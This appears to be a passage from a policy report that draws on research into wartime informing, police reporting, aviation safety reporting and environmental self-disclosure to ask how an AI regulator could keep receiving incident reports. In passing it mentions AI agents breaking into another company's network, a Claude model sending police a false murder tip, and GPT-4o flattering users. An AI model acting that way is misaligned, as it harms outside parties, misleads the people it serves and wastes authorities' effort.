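Suppose norms range from 0 to 10, g is 2, v is 3 and h(m) is 0.8. The community informs with probability 5/10, and the government gains control with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If norms instead range from 1 to 11, the probability of informing falls to 4/10 and the probability of control to 0.32. The government can restore the probability of control to 0.40 by raising services, g, from 2 to 3. Using force alone, it would need h(m) to equal 1, which no finite effort achieves.

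The government in this model provides services even though it does not value civilians' welfare, because services encourage people to inform. Services have this effect only if the community would lose them under rebel control. A road that people can use whoever is in charge does not affect whether they inform. Rebel violence also makes informing more likely, so the rebels have a reason to limit it.

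In an appendix, Berman and colleagues add retaliation by the rebels and harm done by the government. Retaliation makes informing less attractive, as stronger norms in favour of the rebels would. If its expected cost to the community is 1, the chance of control in the example again falls from 0.40 to 0.32. To represent harm from the government's side, they use δ, the share of the violence's cost that civilians still bear when the government is in control. It could come from careless attacks by government troops. The condition for informing becomes

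g + (1 − δ)·v > n

The chance of control in the example is 0.28 when δ is 0.5. The chance falls towards 0.16 as δ approaches 1, because informing no longer protects civilians from the violence.

The same reasoning can apply to the nurse in the invented hospital, although a regulator is not fighting the hospital for territory. Here g would be the benefit she expects if the regulator acts, such as a corrected product, and v the harm to patients if it does not. Her loyalty to colleagues and suspicion of the regulator would make up n, and she might also fear losing her job. The model assumes that informants are anonymous, but anonymity is harder to guarantee if she was the only nurse on duty.

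### Unfair penalties and fear of retaliation

Berman and colleagues built on the model of street gangs in Akerlof and Yellen's *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values* (1994). Akerlof and Yellen assume that residents cooperate less with the police when penalties are harsher or more lenient than they consider fair. Very harsh sentences can therefore increase crime, because gangs can commit more of it before residents turn to the police. In the model, the best penalty is often the one the community considers fair, even though harsher punishment would cost the government nothing extra.

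Akerlof and Yellen also find that more police monitoring can either increase or decrease informing. Monitoring makes a tip more likely to lead to a conviction, which encourages people to inform if they want the offender caught but discourages them if they think the penalty is unfair.

Informing may also depend on whether other people inform. Residents see less point in helping the police if they expect nobody else to help, because the police are then likely to be ineffective and a tip is less likely to achieve anything. Widespread informing and widespread silence can both persist, so a temporary loss of trust might leave an authority with few informants long after the cause of the distrust has gone. Akerlof and Yellen illustrate this with Sicily, where peasants kept quiet about crimes by Mafia members who managed the land. After a prosecutor rounded up the local Mafia in 1924, peasants were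 no longer afraid to inform. The silence returned after the Allied invasion in 1943.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, reach a similar conclusion about harsh penalties using a different model, in which someone might abuse several people and each of them can report it. When the punishment is very large compared with what the offender gains, each potential accuser's decision depends heavily on whether others will report. Reports then become weak evidence that a crime occurred, and crime is common. One remedy they propose is a smaller punishment.

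An authority can also endanger its informants by acting on every tip. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an offender who can threaten a potential informant. If inspectors come only after a complaint, the offender can infer from their arrival that someone has complained. According to the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, an authority that responds too readily to information can stop informants from reporting at all.

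The proposed solution is to make inspections a less reliable sign that someone has complained. Suppose a regulator receives complaints about 10% of hospitals. It inspects 30% of those hospitals and 10% of the others, so an inspected hospital can infer only a 25% chance that someone complained. Once people are willing to complain, the regulator can double both inspection rates without changing that 25%. The drawback is that many genuine complaints don't lead to an inspection, and most inspections are of hospitals that nobody complained about.

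### What happens when the authority changes

The table compares the models' predictions about three kinds of change, and it splits harshness and better detection into two cases each. Every prediction assumes that nothing else changes.

| Change in the authority | Companies reporting themselves | Companies looking for incidents | People informing on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher on incidents that companies report | Less | Less | Less, if the penalties seem unfair |
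| Harsher on concealment | More | Less, if the penalty applies only to companies that knew | Less, if the penalties seem unfair |
| Less trusted | Less | Less | Less |
| Better at finding incidents through outside sources | More | More | More or less, depending on whether the penalties seem fair |
| Better at finding incidents in companies' own files | More | Less | More or less, depending on whether the penalties seem fair |

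The table has two rows for better detection because the effect depends on where the authority gets its information. In the example based on Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, the firm preferred not to look because ignorance cost it $500,000 and a repair cost $600,000. If outside sources raised the chance of detection without an internal investigation from 15% to 25%, ignorance would cost $833,000, and the firm would look as long as the search cost less than $233,000. But if the authority only became better at reading the reports of internal investigations, firms would have more reason not to write them.

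In these models, a loss of trust reduces reporting, but they differ in whether an authority can make up for it by becoming more effective. A company that distrusts the authority and expects R to double from $80,000 to $160,000 will still report if q rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because silence then costs $200,000. In Berman and colleagues' model, greater military effort helps the government use information but doesn't lead the community to provide it. If the community stops providing information, the government's chance of control is zero however much effort it makes.

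The rule for self-reporting implies that a larger penalty for concealment produces more self-reports, while Akerlof and Yellen's model implies that it produces fewer tips if people consider it unfair. Both effects could occur at once, and the loss of tips could cancel the gain in self-reports, because tips are one way an authority catches companies that conceal incidents.

Suppose California raised its maximum fine from $1 million to $5 million. With q at 0.1, the expected cost of silence would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. But if employees thought the new fine excessive and stopped sending tips, q would fall. If it fell below 0.02, the expected cost of silence would be lower than before the increase.

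## Whether people still inform an authority that has harmed them

During the Iraq war, the American-led Coalition and the Iraqi government ran hotlines for civilians to report insurgents. Coalition forces also killed civilians by accident. Researchers can therefore use military records of the tips to test whether people keep informing an authority that has harmed them, and they have used emergency calls to study the same question about American police. In both settings people report someone else, as a nurse would if she reported a faulty AI system, so the evidence is much less relevant to companies that report themselves.

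### Tips to the Coalition in Iraq

Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, obtained declassified figures on weekly tips from 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. The figures survived only as graphs in military briefings, so they reconstructed the numbers by measuring the graphs. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles press reports. In their baseline estimate, each additional civilian killed by Coalition forces reduced the number of tips the Coalition received in that province the next week by about 0.8, while each additional civilian killed by insurgents increased it by about 0.5.

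Comparing violent provinces with quiet ones would have been misleading, because soldiers may do most of their fighting where people already dislike them. Shaver and Shapiro instead compared each province with itself from one week to the next:

change in tips this week = a + b₁ × (change in Coalition killings last week) + b₂ × (change in insurgent killings last week) + controls

Here b₁ is about −0.8 and b₂ is about 0.5, after controlling for the amount of combat, sectarian killings and anything that affected the whole country in a given week. The argument for reading b₁ and b₂ as causal effects is that chance largely decides whether a particular bullet or bomb kills a bystander. The counts exclude killings meant to intimidate, because insurgents might have timed those to stop people informing.

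Several checks support this reading. Tips in one week had almost no relation to killings the next week, as expected if killings affect tips and no hidden trend drives both. Removing any single province did not change the pattern. Tips also rose after insurgent killings, which is evidence against the explanation that frightened people stayed indoors and saw less to report, since that would have reduced tips whichever side did the killing.

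The method can detect only a quick reaction. In the baseline equation, unusually many deaths in one week can affect the number of tips only in the next week. Week-to-week comparisons also remove most slow trends, so if people in a province gradually lost faith in the Coalition over a year, the result would hardly change.

The effects are modest. Coalition forces killed 1.7 civilians in an average province-week, which implies 1.3 fewer tips, or about 5% of the 24 useful tips that a typical (median) province produced. A typical week of insurgent killings is predicted to produce two extra tips. The paper describes this as roughly 10% of the weekly mean, but that is close to the share of the median. The mean in the paper's table is 212, because a few provinces produced very large numbers, and two tips are only about 1% of that. A single tip could still be valuable, as when one led soldiers to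 a bomb factory in western Iraq.

The estimated loss of tips after a Coalition killing was about 60% larger than the gain after an insurgent killing, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.16). If the two effects were really the same size, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because people angry with the Coalition could punish it by doing nothing, as most Iraqis did anyway, while informing on the insurgents was dangerous. Insurgents at checkpoints might search a phone for calls to the hotline, and they would almost certainly torture and kill an informer.

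The hotline also received many abusive and false calls. It received more than 5,000 calls a day, and according to an internal American document, three in four were harassment or death threats. In Basra, there were between 10 and 240 false calls for each genuine one, depending on the day. Shaver and Shapiro therefore used only tips that Coalition and Iraqi staff had rated as useful, sometimes after seeing what came of them. This excludes most of the false and abusive calls, but it makes the count depend partly on staff judgement. If staff became more dismissive of callers after a bad week, the data would show a fall in informing that had not happened.

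The published version of *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) gives smaller figures than the working paper of the same title.

| Estimate | Tips after a Coalition killing | Tips after an insurgent killing |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, baseline | 0.8 fewer | 0.5 more |
| Article, unweighted | No statistically significant change | 0.2 more |
| Article, weighted | 0.64 fewer | 0.24 more |

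The working paper's weighted versions give populous provinces more influence. If the article does the same, the fall in tips after Coalition killings is clear only with that weighting. This is the result that matters to an authority worried about its own conduct, and it is now the less secure of the two. With 13 provinces, though, a real effect could still miss statistical significance.

### What insurgent attacks reveal about informing

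Tips are usually secret, so most research on informing in wartime infers it from insurgents' later behavior. If civilians tell soldiers where the insurgents are, the soldiers can make arrests, and attacks should fall. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this with weekly data from Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and early 2009. Insurgents attacked more after the Coalition killed civilians and less after they had killed civilians themselves.

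The pattern varied with local loyalties. Attacks did not fall after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support, and they did not rise after Coalition killings in mixed areas. People seem to have judged the same kind of harm differently depending on which side they already favoured. Attacks could also have risen after Coalition killings because relatives wanted revenge or insurgents found recruits more easily, even if people informed as much as before. Condra and Shapiro prefer the explanation based on informing, and later data on tips give it some direct support.

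Whether people inform depends on their safety as well as their sympathies. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) studied the spread of mobile phones in Iraq, which could have helped either side. Insurgents used phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, and some threatened phone companies for being slow to put up masts. But civilians could also use mobile phones to call soldiers from a private place, without meeting anyone.

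Shapiro and Weidmann compared two kinds of new tower to separate the effect of phones from the general course of the war. Some towers brought a signal to areas that had little or none, and others added capacity where people could already make calls. Attacks fell by about 40% of their average level around the towers that extended coverage, but there was no such fall around those that added capacity. If the phone company had built wherever violence was about to decline, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

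The study has no data on tips, so it cannot show that people informed more. Violence may also have fallen because the Coalition could track insurgents' phones and listen to their calls. Shapiro and Weidmann point out that the effect was strongest in Sunni areas, where insurgents were best able to punish informers and a safer way to call would have made the most difference. This pattern suggests that tips played a part, but those areas also had the most violence to reduce.

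Other researchers had found that new phone coverage in Africa was associated with slightly more armed conflict. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many governments there could not act on information even when they received it. An anonymous channel is of little use if nobody can follow up on the tips. Australian officials found this when OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tips.

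### Tips in Afghanistan

Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, used much more detailed data from Afghanistan. They analysed 398 districts week by week between 2006 and 2014, using military records that include 97,006 reports from civilians and other human sources. Districts produced more tips in the week after an insurgent attack killed or injured civilians.

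An increase of one standard deviation in such attacks raised tips by 12%. The paper's introduction gives the increase in tips as fourfold, or one more tip every two weeks in an average district, but neither figure fits the paper's tables. An average district already produced one tip every two weeks without the increase. The tables imply about one extra tip every 17 weeks, or roughly 0.18 extra tips for each attack that harmed civilians.

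People also appear to have needed to know whom to blame before informing. Wright and colleagues found that roadside bombs, which people could more easily attribute to the insurgents, led to more tips. They found no increase after mortar and rocket attacks, in which villagers often cannot see who fired.

The tips were useful to the security forces, who found and cleared more roadside bombs in the week after they received more tips about them. The paper reports one additional bomb found and cleared for every 12 such tips, although its estimates imply one for about every 24.

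Wright and colleagues used a survey of 86,524 Afghans from 2013 and 2014, in which about 45% said they would be very likely to report a roadside bomb. The share was 9 to 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians, after allowing for differences such as district and ethnicity. It was 11 to 12 points higher among people who thought the same of the insurgents. The study could not test whether people stopped informing an authority that had hurt them, because the military did not release its records of civilians harmed by government and foreign forces.

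These gaps are far larger than the effects on actual tips in either country, but they are weaker evidence because people were describing what they would do. Someone who already disliked the government might also think it careless and refuse to help it, without the belief causing the refusal.

### Shelling in Chechnya

The most serious contrary evidence comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya, where soldiers shelled villages without trying to distinguish fighters from civilians. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found that insurgents attacked less after the shelling.

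The study covers 159 artillery strikes between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. Most of the strikes came from a base that followed a Russian doctrine of firing at random times to disrupt insurgents' movements. Lyall attributes most of the rest to drunken soldiers and accidents. The choice of village had little to do with how rebellious it was, which made it easier to measure the effect of shelling. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in both for 90 days before and after the strike.

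| Average number of attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Comparison villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24% of the earlier level in the shelled villages. Attacks in neighbouring villages did not rise, so the insurgents had not simply moved there. A first attack was most likely in the two weeks after a strike and became less likely after that, so the insurgents were not waiting for a better moment within the 90 days either.

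The design is strong, arguably stronger than those of the Iraqi studies, because the Russians chose their targets almost at random. The result directly challenges the idea that an authority always suffers when it harms the people whose help it needs. Lyall suggests two reasons for it. Shelling may have disrupted the insurgents' supplies and hiding places. Villagers may also have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, which would matter most to fighters who depended on local support.

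However, Lyall measured attacks and had no data on tips. Frightened villagers may have told the Russians more, or they may have told them nothing and the insurgents attacked less for other reasons. The comparison villages were also within range of the same guns and subject to Russian sweeps, so the study compares more repression with less and cannot show what would have happened under a restrained authority. It covers only 90 days, and Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war.

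A later study by Zhukov, covering Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, suggests that the amount of repression matters. As Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes it, a government does worst when it uses some violence but too little to crush the rebels, because it alienates people without gaining control of them. If so, Iraq and Chechnya could each be typical of wars at its own level of brutality.

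Chechnya shows that people can obey an authority without giving it information. Severe penalties might well make AI companies more careful even if employees and users stopped talking to the regulator. But Lyall could use newspapers, human rights groups, official statements and rebel websites to count attacks, whether or not any villager cooperated with the Russians. An AI regulator that relied on the people it had frightened would have no such independent count.

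### Emergency calls after police violence

In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The city's main newspaper published the story the following February. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) compared emergency calls before and after publication, allowing for crime and earlier calling patterns. It estimated that the story led to about 22,200 fewer calls, with the largest effect in Black neighbourhoods.

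Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that this well-known finding depended on the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story, when the number of calls was far out of line with the other weeks. An extreme value at the end of a series can pull the whole fitted trend towards it. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant effect. Zoorob also analysed just the weeks around publication, when a reaction to the news should be clearest, and found that calls had stayed stable.

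In a published reply, Desmond and his co-authors maintained that police violence does reduce crime reporting. Their original study had also examined other cases of police violence, so the theory does not rest on Jude alone. But the figure of 22,200 calls comes from the Jude analysis and depends on one week of data, which makes it a poor basis for policy.

A fall in emergency calls could reflect less crime rather than less willingness to report it. *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by using data from microphones in eight American cities that detect gunfire whether or not anyone reports it. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, the number of emergency calls per detected gunshot fell sharply, in white neighbourhoods as well as others, and stayed lower for months.

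This is better evidence of a change in reporting than a count of calls alone. But it concerns an exceptional event, and the pandemic under way at the time or the huge protests that followed might also have changed how people used the emergency number. The Milwaukee dispute and the study of 2020 are compatible if local scandals have little effect on reporting and national ones have a large effect, but two cases are too few to establish that.

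### Immigration enforcement and silent victims

Some immigrants take a risk when they call the police, even if they did nothing wrong in the incident they are reporting. Between 2008 and 2013 the United States introduced Secure Communities, a programme under which the fingerprints of people arrested by local police also went to the immigration authorities. *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) studied its effects with a national survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those they never reported.

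Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes to the police, and crimes against Hispanic people increased. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that crime increased largely because offenders had less to fear when victims were less likely to report them. The total number of crimes reported to the police did not change.

For example, suppose a community suffers 100 crimes a year and reports half of them, so the police hear of 50. If the reporting rate then drops to 40% and offenders respond by committing 125 crimes, the police still hear of 50. Their records would show no change, even though crime had risen by a quarter. Only the survey could reveal the increase, because it did not depend on anyone's willingness to approach the police.

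Relaxing immigration enforcement seems to increase crime reporting. *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) found in Dallas police records that Hispanic residents reported more crimes after a 2015 federal policy focused enforcement on people convicted of serious crimes. A rise in reports could also reflect a rise in crime, so the national survey is stronger evidence, but the two results are consistent.

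In these studies the deterrent was a standing policy, and people could see that it might apply to them. That may explain why the evidence is more consistent than that from Milwaukee, where most residents only read about what the police had done to someone else.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The harm an AI regulator might do is milder than killing its informants' neighbours. It might, for example, leak the name of someone who complained, punish a hospital that most of its staff think acted reasonably, or pass a user's private conversations to the police without good cause. Nobody has measured how many reports an authority loses through such mistakes, and the number cannot be inferred by scaling down the estimates from Iraq.

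The situations of possible informants can still be compared, but the assessments of AI users, employees and outsiders below are judgements, because there are no equivalent data on them.

| Informant | Main risk in reporting | Anonymity | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian in Iraq | Torture or death at the hands of insurgents | Good on a hotline, unless someone searched the phone | Saying nothing, which was normal |
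| Resident calling the police | Revenge by the offender; for some immigrants, deportation | Often poor, because officers come to the door | Few in an emergency |
| User of an AI system | Losing an account, or exposing their own misuse | Poor if the complaint quotes a conversation | The developer, social media, the press |
| Employee of a developer or deployer | Dismissal, or the hostility of colleagues | Poor if few people knew of the event | Managers, colleagues, the press |
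| Patient or other affected outsider | Usually small | Hard to combine with a claim for compensation | The hospital, a court, the press |

AI informants face less severe retaliation than informants in Iraq did, but it can still be enough to keep them quiet because most also have less to gain from reporting. An Iraqi who gave a good tip might prevent a bomb on their own street, whereas a nurse who reports a faulty dose mostly protects patients she will never meet. If people have little to lose or gain by reporting, a small increase in risk or a small loss of faith in the regulator might decide whether they do it. Legal protection for AI company staff who speak out would reduce their risk but would not change their opinion of the regulator.

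Anonymity may be harder to provide for users than it was for informants in Iraq, where many people might have seen the same insurgent hide a weapon. A developer also keeps logs, which insurgents did not have. If a user sends a regulator the exact words of a harmful answer and the regulator passes them on, the developer can search its logs for the account that received them. To protect the user, the regulator would have to describe the problem in general terms, which would make it harder for the developer to find and fix.

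An anonymous channel will also attract useless messages. An AI regulator would probably receive fewer death threats than the Iraqi hotline did, but it could receive many automated complaints like the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police. Someone has to sort the useful reports from the rest, and people who hear nothing back may conclude that the authority ignored them.

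The Iraqi case differs most from AI oversight in what people can do instead of informing the authority. Iraqis who no longer trusted the Coalition could withhold what they knew, and the authorities then went without it. AI users who distrust a regulator can still complain to the developer or post a screenshot, as ChatGPT users did when GPT-4o began flattering them. Some of that information will reach the regulator, but it may arrive late and without the details needed to investigate.

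The Afghan finding about mortars was that people informed more when they could tell who had hurt them. People harmed by an AI system may not know that it was involved. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, and a patient's family may never learn that a model recommended the dose. Such people will not report an AI incident, however much they trust the authority, because they do not know that there was one.

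The studies of immigrants are probably the closest match for employees who hide their use of AI, like the nurse who put her question to a chatbot on her own phone. If the hospital's rules forbade that, she would have to admit breaking them to report the bad advice. A crime victim without legal status is in a similar position, because reporting the crime could draw attention to their status. In the American studies, immigrants' willingness to report seems to have depended on whether the authority receiving the report might also use it against them. A regulator could therefore learn more from employees who hide their use of AI by promising not to give their names to their employers, but those employees could quickly stop reporting if it broke that promise.

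Companies that report their own incidents supply evidence against themselves, whereas civilians in Iraq who gave tips did not expect the Coalition to punish them for what the tips contained. A legal department's decision to report an incident also probably depends more on the penalties it expects than on the grief and anger that may explain much of the reaction in Iraq.

When the invented company with 100 events a year was most wary, outsiders found about 8 of the events it had not reported. If all of those discoveries came from tips, the regulator would lose less than half an event a year to a 5% fall in tips, which is the fall that an average week of Coalition killings implied in Iraq. It would lose about 3 a year if a third of the outside informants stopped giving tips permanently. Both losses are much smaller than the 21 events it lost when the company halved its own reporting rate.

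## Whether firms and professionals still report when they expect punishment

A pilot who reports straying from her assigned altitude gives the authorities evidence against herself, as does a developer that reports a break-in by its own AI agents. Aviation has decades of experience in asking people to report their own mistakes, and some countries have changed how they protect people who do.

### How American pilots report their own mistakes

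In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit high ground, killing all 92 people on board. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to that crash. According to the aviation magazine *Flying*, the accident exposed how little safety information the industry shared.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that this would protect the anonymity of reporters and everyone else involved, and so bring in more information.

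The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of a safety problem.
2. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of reporting.
3. NASA's analysts study the report and remove anything that could identify people or companies.
4. NASA publishes its findings for the public, the industry and the FAA.

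A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports for discipline, according to NASA (2021). If the FAA learns of the same event from another source, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent record of violations. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

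The waiver is worth little when the authority would probably never discover the violation, and so is a reduced fine for companies that report themselves. If a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 1% chance of discovering her mistake, a report saves her only $200 on average. Pilots who report such mistakes must want to improve safety, and they must trust NASA to keep their names secret.

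Anonymity is easier to promise to pilots than to AI developers. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes in similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a few companies could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so editing a report of it would not have hidden OpenAI's identity. NASA's approach suits hospitals and other deployers better because there are so many of them.

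Wei and Heim find that reporting systems seldom both produce safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because fines deter people from making the reports that would provide the lessons. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including flight attendants, technicians and its own staff.

Some airlines also run reporting programmes for their employees in agreement with the FAA and the unions. Between 2006 and 2008, Delta, Comair, US Airways and American suspended theirs for pilots after disputes with the unions, partly over discipline. The evidence about what pilots did next is anecdotal. Pilots could no longer report to the suspended programmes, so the suspensions don't show how willing they were to report. A better measure would be whether pilots at those airlines sent more reports to NASA.

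### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines objected, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Christensen, one of its directors.

The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law on flight safety reporting in 2001. The new law made reporting compulsory, barred the aviation authority from releasing reports, and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who had sent them. An official who breaches this confidentiality commits an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

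Denmark described the early results of its new reporting system in a paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The system covers events that affected or could have affected safety but were not accidents or official "incidents", so most would count as near misses in this report. Reports of operational events, which pilots had filed under the old system, rose by more than 75%.

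| Period | Protection for reporters | Reports to the Danish authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | No legal guarantee of secrecy or immunity | Baseline |
| 1998 | The same, after the forced release of reports | Half the 1996 number |
| 2002 | Legal secrecy and immunity, with a duty to report | 3,617 |
| August 2001 to March 2007 | The same | About 3,700 a year on average |

Much of the 75% rise may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. The paper gives no base year, but if pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and the rise started from that level, the new number would be only about 88% of the 1996 one (0.5 × 1.75). But recovery can't explain the reports about air traffic control. These made up 24% of the 2002 total, or about 870, and many described kinds of events that had gone unreported before.

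The duty to report probably explains less of the increase than the protection does. The authority would rarely discover a near miss if everyone involved kept quiet, so a pilot who ignored the duty faced little risk. But some airlines may have told staff to report because the law required it, and Denmark introduced all three changes together.

The reports also revealed a risk of aircraft entering runways without permission, and the authority then ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the rise by teaching pilots to recognise such events. The later fall more likely reflects safer flying than less reporting, because the authority was still receiving plenty of reports overall, although private pilots alone could have become less willing to report.

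Dekker and Laursen state that reports have increased hugely in every reporting system that has switched to confidentiality. One of the works they cite for this is by Nørbjerg, an incident investigator at Denmark's air traffic control company, so their claim is not independent evidence for the Danish result.

### The Dutch prosecution of air traffic controllers

In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 ahead and abandoned the take-off. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court found them at fault but did not punish them, according to the journalist Moxon. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* records that the prosecutor had described the case as something of a legal test.

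SKYbrary also reports that controllers submitted 50% fewer incident reports over the years of the proceedings. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gave the same figure while seeking legal protection for controllers. The percentage is weak evidence without the number of reports, because a fall from 20 to 10 might be due to chance, while a fall from 4,000 to 2,000 would be hard to explain that way.

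Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, examined the wider effect of prosecutions on Dutch aviation. Houtman had worked for the aviation police for about 20 years before moving to air traffic control. The study used 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, and found that people in some areas of aviation were less willing to report. The evidence is mainly qualitative, so it can help explain why people might stay silent but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many do.

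People may report freely because they do not know the risk. Houtman asked a young pilot about an imaginary collision in which she had not seen the other aircraft. She said she would tell the police everything, and was appalled to hear that doing so could get her arrested. One well-publicised trial could therefore reduce reporting even if prosecutors became no stricter, because people would learn of a risk they had always faced.

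The controllers were not punished, but they went through years of legal proceedings. Even without a fine, their colleagues could reasonably have expected reporting to become riskier. The Netherlands has since had the aviation authority's reporting centre check reports for signs of intent or gross negligence, and prosecutors have no direct access to them.

### When companies disclose environmental violations

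Companies can weigh the consequences of reporting with the help of lawyers. Under the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had since 1995, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

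Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, investigated which facilities accepted the offer. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the model of a company that reports when it expects reporting to do it less harm than silence. An inspection makes discovery seem more likely, and immunity reduces the risk of disclosing.

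Disclosures may have followed inspections for reasons other than fear of discovery. An inspector may teach managers to recognise violations they had overlooked, which would improve detection (d) as well as the reporting rate (r). Inspectors also tend to visit facilities with more problems, which have more to disclose. Statistical controls can reduce the effect of this selection but can't remove it completely. Like fear of discovery, neither explanation requires companies to trust the EPA.

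In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the same researchers studied what happened after companies disclosed violations. Regulators shifted their attention away from those companies, and the companies improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Some of the improvement in compliance could simply reflect fewer inspections, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. The improvement in environmental performance is harder to explain this way.

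Threats seem to have been less useful for getting companies to keep their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined facilities subject to federal air pollution law between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were also less likely to follow through.

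These studies count disclosures or measure what companies did afterwards, but a regulator also needs to know how serious the disclosed violations are. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the typical violation disclosed under the Audit Policy was minor, and that many of the disclosures concerned failures to keep records or file reports. In earlier theoretical work, they had warned that companies might disclose small violations to divert attention from larger ones.

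The finding also has more innocent explanations. Paperwork violations are common and easy to recognise, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Whatever the explanation, the regulator's information is incomplete. A factory with 20 paperwork violations and 5 chemical leaks could disclose 18 of the paperwork violations and none of the leaks. It would have disclosed 72% of its violations, but the regulator would still know nothing about the leaks. Similarly, an AI developer could report dozens of minor filter failures without mentioning that an agent had entered another company's network.

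### Strict enforcement and escalating penalties

Bardach and Kagan (1982), in *Going by the Book*, argue that companies withhold information from regulators who apply rules too literally. For example, an inspector might fine a factory for a faded warning label as readily as for a dangerous machine. The factory's managers would then see the inspector as unreasonable, answer only the questions they had to, and send other requests to their lawyers. In Bardach and Kagan's account, an inspector who overlooked the label and asked for help with the machine would learn more from the managers.

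The argument relies heavily on accounts from inspectors and companies, which can show resentment and evasion but not how much information companies withheld. Under Bardach and Kagan's remedy, a company might volunteer trivial problems to earn leniency on serious ones. The minor violations disclosed to the EPA are consistent with that worry.

Bardach and Kagan could be right even though Short and Toffel found that enforcement increased disclosure. After a strict inspection, a factory might formally disclose more violations to avoid a fine, while its engineers stop mentioning their doubts to inspectors. The EPA's records would include the disclosures but wouldn't show that the engineers had stopped raising doubts. Early warnings about AI, such as the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May, may be especially likely to go unmentioned because the state reporting laws seldom cover them.

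In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite try to combine cooperation with the threat of punishment in a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and, if a company keeps resisting, moves up to warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates again.

Persuasion takes few resources and avoids offending companies that intend to comply. But dishonest companies could take advantage of a regulator that only used persuasion, so Ayres and Braithwaite want severe penalties available as a last resort. They expect regulators to use those penalties rarely, because companies will usually cooperate if they know that resistance can lead to them.

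A regulator can respond in this way only if it knows whether a company is cooperating. For example, OpenAI's silence towards RubyGems would call for persuasion and better monitoring if the company had missed the attack, but for a harsher response if it had concealed the attack. A regulator that discovers only one concealed incident in ten will treat a dishonest company as cooperative most of the time.

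### Tax experiments on trust and power

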